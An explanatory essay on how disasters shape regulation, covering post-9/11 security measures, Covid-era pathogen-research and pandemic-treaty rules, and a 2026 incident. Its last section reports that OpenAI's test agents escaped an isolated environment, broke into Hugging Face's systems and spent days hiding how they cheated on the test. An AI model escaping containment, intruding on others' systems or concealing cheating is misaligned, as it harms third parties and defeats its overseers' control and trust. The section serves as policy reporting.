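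The inputs are mostly guesses. No one knows how often al-Qaeda could have repeated the attacks, and Stewart and Mueller have no evidence for splitting the benefit equally between doors, marshals and passengers. They justify their figure for pre-boarding precautions partly by the lack of successful hijackings since 2001, but that could also be because nobody tried.

Still, the comparison holds even if the estimates are far off. The doors would be worth their cost even if they removed only 1.33 percent of the risk. If attacks like September 11 came once a century, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, still within the usual range. The marshals would have to remove 30 percent of the risk to be worth their cost, and they were probably on far fewer than 30 percent of flights.

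Counting only deaths leaves out economic damage, which Stewart and Mueller argue is roughly offset by the hidden costs of taxation that they also omit. That assumption may understate the damage from an attack on this scale. But if each repeat cost the economy $200 billion, or an average of $20 billion a year, the marshals' 1.67 percent would be worth about $330 million a year. Adding five lives a year at $10 million each brings the annual benefit to about $380 million, less than half of what the marshals cost.

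The doors also created a risk that the calculation does not include. Stewart and Mueller mention, as an unlikely scenario, that someone who got control of a cockpit could use its strengthened door to keep others out. The rule requiring the doors was meant to keep dangerous people out of the cockpit and did not account for a dangerous pilot. In March 2015 a co-pilot of the German airline Germanwings locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

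### Driving instead of flying

In the last three months of 2001, Americans flew between 12 and 20 percent fewer miles each month than a year earlier. Driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying, so if many people drove instead, some would have died as a result.

In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) used government traffic data to estimate how many more people died on the roads after the attacks. He compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each average because crashes had been running slightly above average earlier in 2001. Over the twelve months from October 2001, he found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, so he estimated 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers he counted on the four planes.

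Gigerenzer bases his case for a switch from planes to cars on where and when people drove more. Traffic on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, had been growing by 1 percent a year before the attacks. In the last three months of 2001 it was up 5.2 percent. Both the extra driving and the extra crashes faded after about a year. He cautions that this kind of study cannot rule out every other explanation.

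*Driving fatalities after 9/11*, by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, estimates that there were 344 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total, after allowing for weather, road conditions and longer trends. Another version of the paper gives 327 a month and as many as 2,300 in total. It attributes only about 185 of the 327 to people driving more miles, and the rest to driving becoming more dangerous per mile, perhaps because drivers were stressed or distracted.

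Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, at the University of Michigan, challenged the simple account more directly. They counted 1,018 more road deaths than expected in the three months after the attacks, according to the university's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). But 45 percent of the increase was on local roads. Deaths on rural interstates, where most people driving instead of flying would have been, were only 1 percent above expectations. Pedestrians and cyclists, who were unlikely to be making trips they would otherwise have flown, also accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra deaths.

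The totals differ more than they appear to, because Gigerenzer's covers a whole year. For the last three months of 2001, his figures imply about 340 extra deaths, a third of what the other two teams found for roughly the same period. All three found more deaths than expected, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how each team predicted the number of deaths without the attacks. Where the extra deaths occurred also suggests that fear of flying caused only some of them.

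Evidence from other countries is no clearer. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reports 214 extra cyclist casualties in the six months after the 2005 bombings of London's public transport, but no detectable rise in car accidents.

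People who were afraid to fly would have driven whatever Congress did, so these deaths cannot be blamed on the new laws. The laws themselves had a smaller effect on travel. Blalock and colleagues measured it by comparing airports that started screening checked bags at different times, and by comparing passengers who started their trips at an airport with those changing planes there, who did not have to go through security again. Bag screening reduced the number of passengers starting trips by about 6 percent, while the switch to federal passenger screeners made almost no difference. They estimated that over 100 people who drove to avoid the inconvenience died on the road. Schneier's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes a much higher figure of 500 or more deaths a year alongside references to Blalock and colleagues' work, but their 2007 paper does not support it.

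### The phone records

In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The program ran on the president's authority until 2006, when the surveillance court approved it under Section 215. That section covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government argued that all the phone records were relevant because some of them might be. The public learned of the court's order in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked it.

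The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that grew out of a 9/11 Commission recommendation, examined the telephone records program with access to classified material. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) recommended ending the program. The majority concluded that the program had no viable legal foundation in Section 215. They had not found "a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation (quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*).

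The program came closest to a success when it helped identify a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without it. Defenders also argued that the program could have located Mihdhar in California before September 11 through his calls to a house in Yemen that the NSA was already monitoring. The board answered that investigators could have traced calls to one known number without collecting everyone's records.

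Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They gave more weight to other uses of the records, such as quickly establishing that a foreign plotter had no contacts in the United States. That is a reasonable way to value the records, but it does little to answer the legal objection. Later in 2014 the board judged a different NSA program, aimed at foreigners abroad, to be valuable and mostly lawful, so it was not hostile to surveillance in general.

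Congress ended bulk collection in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those linked to particular suspects. The NSA had technical trouble with this narrower version and stopped using it by early 2019. In March 2020 Section 215 lapsed, along with the power to use roving wiretaps in intelligence cases, because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal. The rule on business records went back to its 1998 form, except in investigations already under way.

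### Twenty-four years of shoes

On December 22, 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami, but passengers and crew overpowered him. American screeners began asking people to take off their shoes, and in 2006 the TSA made this compulsory for nearly everyone. Many other countries never required it. The Department of Homeland Security ended the routine requirement in July 2025, more than twenty-three years after Reid's attempt.

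The TSA had found it hard to relax a rule before. In March 2013 it said it would allow small pocketknives in cabins again, arguing that they could no longer help anyone take over a plane. Flight attendants, airlines and members of Congress objected, and the agency gave up the plan in June. Mueller and Stewart, writing for the Cato Institute, argue that officials are too afraid of how people will react if they relax a measure that isn't worth its cost. An official who drops a useless rule could be blamed for the next attack, which is worse for them than annoying travellers a little every day.

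The phone records program ended sooner partly because Section 215 had an expiry date. Congress had to vote to keep the power, so after Snowden's leak, members who opposed it could refuse to renew it. The shoe rule had no expiry date, so the TSA could leave it in place without anyone having to defend it.

### What deterrence can explain

Defenders of the post-2001 measures say their main benefit is deterrence, which a count of foiled attacks misses because a terrorist who sees airport security and gives up leaves no record. Air marshals had made 59 arrests by the time of Stewart and Mueller's study, none related to terrorism, but there would also have been no terrorism arrests if the marshals had deterred every hijacker.

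The argument is sound, but deterrence can sometimes be observed. Hijackers seized American planes more than a hundred times between 1968 and 1972. In January 1973 the government began requiring airlines to screen all passengers, and hijackings fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to a handful a year. Screening does not explain the whole drop, because a few weeks after it began, Cuba, where many hijackers had been going, agreed to prosecute or return them. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that terrorists took hostages in other ways more often. Attacks on the scale of September 11 are too rare for a similar before-and-after comparison.

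The plots that followed offer some indirect evidence that locked doors and hostile passengers made hijacking look hopeless. Reid, the group in Britain that planned to bring liquid explosives onto flights in 2006, and the man who hid a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit in 2009 all aimed to blow up planes rather than take them over. The plots are weaker evidence that marshals deterred hijackers. Stewart and Mueller accept that marshals probably deter some people, but a hijacker who knew how few there were could expect at least nine flights in ten to have none.

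Deterrence cannot justify the bulk collection of phone records in the same way, because a measure deters only people who know about it. The government kept the program secret for as long as it could.

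## Covid-19 and the rules on dangerous pathogen research

The UN Security Council bound every UN member to new rules within seventeen days of the September 11 attacks. Covid-19 killed thousands of times as many people, but almost seven years after the first cases, countries still cannot sign the main treaty they negotiated in response. The United States has only recently decided which experiments on dangerous viruses it will refuse to fund.

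Official counts put deaths from Covid-19 at just over 7 million. They miss many people who died without a test or in countries that record deaths poorly, so researchers also estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in normal years. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a range of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths.

Covid was an unusual focusing event because it hit almost every country, rather than one place or group, and lasted about three years. Governments were busy with their own emergencies for much of the time when they might have agreed on rules for the next pandemic.

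### Animals and laboratories

A pandemic can start when a virus passes from animals to people, usually through farming, hunting or the wildlife trade, or when a virus escapes from a laboratory. SARS, a relative of Covid that killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003, first reached people from animals, probably through civets and other wildlife on sale in southern China. After the outbreak ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one of them.

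The risks from wildlife markets and careless laboratory work need different rules, because closing markets or improving laboratories reduces only one of them. Both risks exist whichever one caused Covid, so in principle governments could have dealt with both without knowing how the pandemic began.

China acted quickly on the risk from animals. On February 24, 2020, its legislature banned eating most wild land animals and trading them for food, though people could still farm them for fur and traditional medicine. China had also banned civet sales after SARS, but it lifted that ban within months. The 2020 ban was broader and has lasted much longer. It is probably the clearest case of Covid leading to a fast rule aimed at a plausible cause.

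### What the new health rules require

When Covid began, the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, required governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. That version of the regulations dated from 2005 and was shaped largely by the SARS outbreak. On January 30, 2020, WHO declared an emergency, the highest alarm the regulations allowed. Many governments did little until March, when WHO's director-general began using the word "pandemic", which had no legal force.

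In June 2024 WHO's members amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and to require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying them out. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and they took effect that September for the countries that had not rejected them. The amendments fix a defect in how WHO raises the alarm, but WHO still cannot send inspectors into a country without its permission or punish a government that hides an outbreak.

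WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after more than three years of talks. Countries that join must make plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including measures against laboratory accidents and the spread of disease from animals. They must also strengthen their health systems and set terms for publicly funded research that help other countries get the resulting products. Many of these duties depend on a country's own laws and resources, so a government could do rather little and still claim to comply.

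The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations, or to change national laws. Its drafters said so explicitly because opponents in several countries had claimed the opposite. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that the agreement's guidance on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparedness is either missing or non-binding.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO and pulled American negotiators out of the talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Much of the world's vaccine research and manufacturing is American, so other governments are negotiating vaccine sharing without a country that would probably make many of the vaccines.

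### The missing annex

Governments could adopt the agreement in 2025 partly because they postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Under the outline already in the agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their output available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

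According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, nobody can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline.

The disagreement is mostly about what users of the sequences must promise. Poorer countries want companies that use the sequences to sign enforceable contracts, while richer countries want to let users view them anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* points out that anonymous access would leave poorer countries sharing their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. The richer countries' position has some merit, since scientists can work faster if they don't have to register or sign anything first, but no one can hold an anonymous user to an obligation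 to supply vaccines.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing basic terms, such as the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and which laboratories and databases would take part. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and some of the delegations he spoke to saw no reason to rush. The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks in November, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The latest round ended on November 13 without a finished text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

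### Ferrets, anthrax and the pause of 2014

The American rules on risky pathogen experiments predate Covid. By 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics replied that they had created the kind of virus they feared. People now call such work gain-of-function research, because it gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability.

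In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a series of accidents. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody fell ill. In October the Obama administration stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause work already under way.

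A few near misses in 2014 halted this research within four months, while Covid took years to change the rules. Nobody disputed what had happened in the 2014 accidents or which government had to deal with them. Officials also already had a proposal, because scientists had been arguing about the ferret experiments since 2011.

The pause ended in December 2017. Under White House guidance from that January, the health department would review experiments likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before funding them. The system relied on funding officials to spot such projects, and they sent only a handful for review. In May 2024 the Biden administration extended this kind of oversight to all federal agencies and a wider range of pathogens, effective May 6, 2025.

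### The order of 2025 and the policy of 2026

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They took more than fourteen months, dating the replacement July 20, 2026, and releasing it eight days later (United States Government, 2026).

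The new policy forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and thinks it rules out both the ferret experiments and work that recreates the 1918 flu virus.

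Projects that only might produce such an outcome go to a single independent review body instead of the agency that wants to fund them. Researchers must certify in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say fall outside them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

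*Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, calls this the first explicit prohibition. It is stricter than the 2014 pause, which was temporary and covered three kinds of virus. But it still leaves room for discretion, because someone has to judge which consequences are significant and, according to a footnote, weigh the possible medical benefits as well.

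Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether. The same article reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If officials usually apply the definition this way, they are stopping much research that is very unlikely to start a pandemic.

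In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explained that the suspended projects were to stay on hold until the agencies had written detailed guidance and set up the review body. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) says the policy takes effect in mid-November 2026. The policy itself is inconsistent, allowing 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another.

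A larger gap is that the ban covers only federally funded research. Universities that receive federal money must report risky work they do with other funds, but the United States Government concedes that stopping privately funded experiments would need a new law. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, even though an AI-assisted pandemic is one of the disasters people most often expect to trigger rules on AI.

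A ban on certain experiments also does not make laboratories safer for the work that continues. The researchers who caught SARS in laboratories in 2003 and 2004 were infected by a virus that had not been enhanced. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August addresses this risk more directly. It would replace genetic engineering safety guidelines written almost fifty years ago with a policy covering all biological hazards. NIH took comments on the draft until October 19.

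### An origin nobody could establish

Attribution, meaning agreement on what caused the harm and who is responsible, was straightforward for Chernobyl because other countries could trace the fallout to a Soviet reactor. No such agreement has been reached on Covid. In June 2025 WHO's expert group on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence supported spread from animals, directly from bats or through another species. The group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested, including genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

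The experts did not fully agree either. One member of the group resigned and three others asked it to take their names off the report. American intelligence agencies had also split. Several leaned towards an animal origin, while the FBI, the Department of Energy and later the CIA leaned towards a laboratory, mostly with low confidence.

In the United States, the question of Covid-19's origin became partisan within months. Trump and his allies promoted the laboratory theory in the spring of 2020, and many Democrats and scientists prematurely dismissed it as a conspiracy theory. In December 2024 a Republican-led House committee concluded that a laboratory accident was the likely cause, and its Democratic members issued a separate report. Administrations of both parties tightened the rules on risky research, but because Trump's administration started over, the country was between sets of rules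 for more than a year.

Relations between governments suffered too. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic in April 2020, China responded with heavy tariffs on Australian barley and restrictions on other goods. This may have discouraged smaller countries from making similar calls.

### Whether a known origin would have helped

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak response on the dispute over Covid-19's origin and distrust of experts, but also on WHO's lack of power and on governments putting national interests first. If national interests alone were enough to weaken the response, knowing the origin would have made little difference.

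The fight over the annex supports this view, because it has nothing to do with where Covid came from. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members took four years to agree on a sharing system for pandemic influenza. Rich countries bought most of the early Covid vaccines in 2021, and they would surely have done the same if scientists had found the infected animal.

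Scientists linked SARS to animals within months, but the regulations that followed still gave WHO no way to compel a government to cooperate. Governments had also turned down laboratory inspections long before Covid. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added them, arguing that inspections would endanger its biodefence work and its companies' secrets.

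The origin of the virus still matters, and national interests helped to keep it unknown. China had an obvious reason to withhold records that might have led others to hold it responsible for millions of deaths. If a laboratory accident had been proven, voters in many countries would have demanded to know what their own laboratories were doing, and research institutions would have found it much harder to argue that the risk was theoretical.

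National interests explain the weak Pandemic Agreement better than the uncertain origin of Covid-19 does, because the hardest disputes over the agreement would have arisen after any pandemic. The uncertain origin probably mattered more for the rules on experiments. Proof of a laboratory accident could have led to strict national laws within a year or two, including on private research, but it would have been much less likely to persuade China or the United States to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

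## The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but some got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Fox News. No one was injured, and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models.

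In September, Chris Painter, the head of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. He also testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide how they cheated on the test, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

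The break-in did very little harm compared with the earlier disasters, and OpenAI accepted responsibility within days. The case therefore tests whether governments will act on a warning when hardly anyone was hurt.

Some experts had said it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to move policymakers, and Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the break-in was that event. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told them the incident might not bring regulation by itself. He thought it would add to earlier alarms, such as the one in April over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. His prediction seems about right so far.

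### Bills, inquiries and promises

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to the break-in.

| Response | Kind | Latest known step | Part played by the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | In a House committee in late November | Gave it publicity, but the text already existed |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | One sponsor began rewriting it in November | Probably small, since it grew out of a June draft |
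| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill | A senator blocked it on September 16 | Contributed, along with other alarms |
| Senator Hawley's investigation | Inquiry | Subcommittee hearing on September 30 | Caused it, with help from a researcher's resignation |
| Federal Trade Commission probe | Inquiry | An official confirmed it on September 30 | None at the start, since it began earlier |
| White House accord | Promise | Six companies signed in September | Contributed, along with other alarms |
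| US–China incident channel | Promise | The United States announced it on September 25 | Unclear |
| Suit by a legal nonprofit | Lawsuit | Filed on September 29 | Caused it |
| Suit by California | Lawsuit | Filed on November 16 | Caused it |

### A bill that was ready before the news

The AI Kill Switch Act reached the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its sponsors were Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls the break-in the trigger. But the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The break-in may have influenced when the sponsors introduced the bill, but they had already written it. Moran also had a draft of an AI Incident Reporting Act dated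 June 23.

In his own explanation, Lieu pointed to an earlier event, the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. The order barred only foreigners from the company's two most powerful models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until July 1, as Tom's Hardware explains. Lieu argued that the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, and that it needed options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

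The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, and an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order.

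The bill leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an article his office posted, Lieu calls them a difficult problem because a company cannot fix a model it has already released online.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3. Without a vote by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

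A Senate bill with a similar aim failed sooner. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On September 16 he asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that day that Congress had almost no chance left to pass anything before the November elections.

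The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and would stop states from adding their own obligations in those areas. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

### A resignation and a hearing

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on September 10, seven weeks after the company's announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI and METR had published detailed reports. Two days before Hawley acted, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hawley used the recent warnings in his letter to OpenAI and asked for internal communications by October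 1 (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. That week Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were reacting to Coxon as well as to the break-in. The break-in gave Hawley something to investigate, but he started only when further news prompted him to.

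Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing on September 30. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody knew how many similar incidents had gone unreported. Much of the argument was about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

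### Promises and a probe

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. The break-in was one of several reasons for the accord, since the industry's leaders were by then openly discussing whether to slow down.

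The government's voluntary reviews of new models predate the break-in. On June 2, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let officials test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

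On September 25, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel through which it and China could discuss AI incidents. The channel's purpose is similar to that of the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, but that treaty required its members to report accidents. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, so it is hard to say how much the break-in contributed to the channel's creation.

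State legislatures have done more than Congress. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for audits, told the Associated Press that several states had begun passing AI laws aggressively. But most of the state laws signed in September cannot have originated with the break-in. In California, for example, legislators had to introduce most of their 2026 bills by February, and the governor had until the end of September to sign them. At most, the break-in could have helped such bills pass their final votes.

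### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's law against unauthorised access to computers. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, could matter more. The state began investigating after the attack, which it now calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He says the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

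California is suing to make OpenAI monitor its agents, secure its test environments, pay $2,500 per violation and give up any profits from practices the state calls risky (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Of all the responses, the lawsuit is the most clearly caused by the break-in and asks most directly for safer testing. But a judge has to agree, and an order would bind only OpenAI.

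OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that California had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to its published reports and new safeguards. If every major lab does have this problem, OpenAI's reply is a fairly good argument for a rule that covers them all.

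### The case against new rules

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation at first. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Kahn and Forlini that the guardrails on closed models block a lot of legitimate security work, because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. Few people in Washington wanted to hear this. Hugging Face had defended itself with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own servers.

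Delangue therefore wants defenders to have unrestricted open models. His company hosts such models, so he has an interest in keeping them unrestricted, but the difficulty he describes is real. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, and said they would then owe some protection to the companies that could no longer use those models to defend themselves.

The Trump administration opposed state AI laws before the break-in. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Two months later the White House told Utah's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill, written by a Republican, had cleared a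 state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The administration has nevertheless intervened with individual companies. It restricted Anthropic's models in June and also asked OpenAI to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the break-in. It seems more willing to intervene case by case than to accept rules set in advance for everyone. The Kill Switch Act would partly suit that preference, since Trump's officials would decide when to order a shutdown.

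### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Before the vote, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

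Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour. Several Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, but it would be harder to get that many to defy a president of their own party.

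The Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work. A new caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills and look into the causes of future incidents. Purser thinks the next Congress could strike a deal. The Associated Press reported in early December that there was no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

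The AI measures closest to becoming law that month were three bills restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which had little to do with runaway agents. Congressional leaders had agreed to put them into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills had been in development for months, and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset helped them advance. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed.

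### Whether the break-in moved public opinion

Supporters of new rules cite polls. For example, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a figure from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that 86 percent of voters want a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems. The release came out two days after OpenAI's announcement, so the group probably polled voters before most people had heard of the break-in. If so, the poll measured support that existed before the news spread.

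An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A single poll taken after the break-in cannot show whether opinion changed, and many people already held similar views. In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute reported that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down, though the two figures are hard to compare because the polls were worded differently.

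In an exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. But the poll question combined AI with data centers, and many people who dislike data centers are thinking about water and electricity bills. Outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in the days after the election also added to concern about AI, although the administration said they were not linked. In polls taken since then, the effect of the break-in will be hard to separate from that of the outages.

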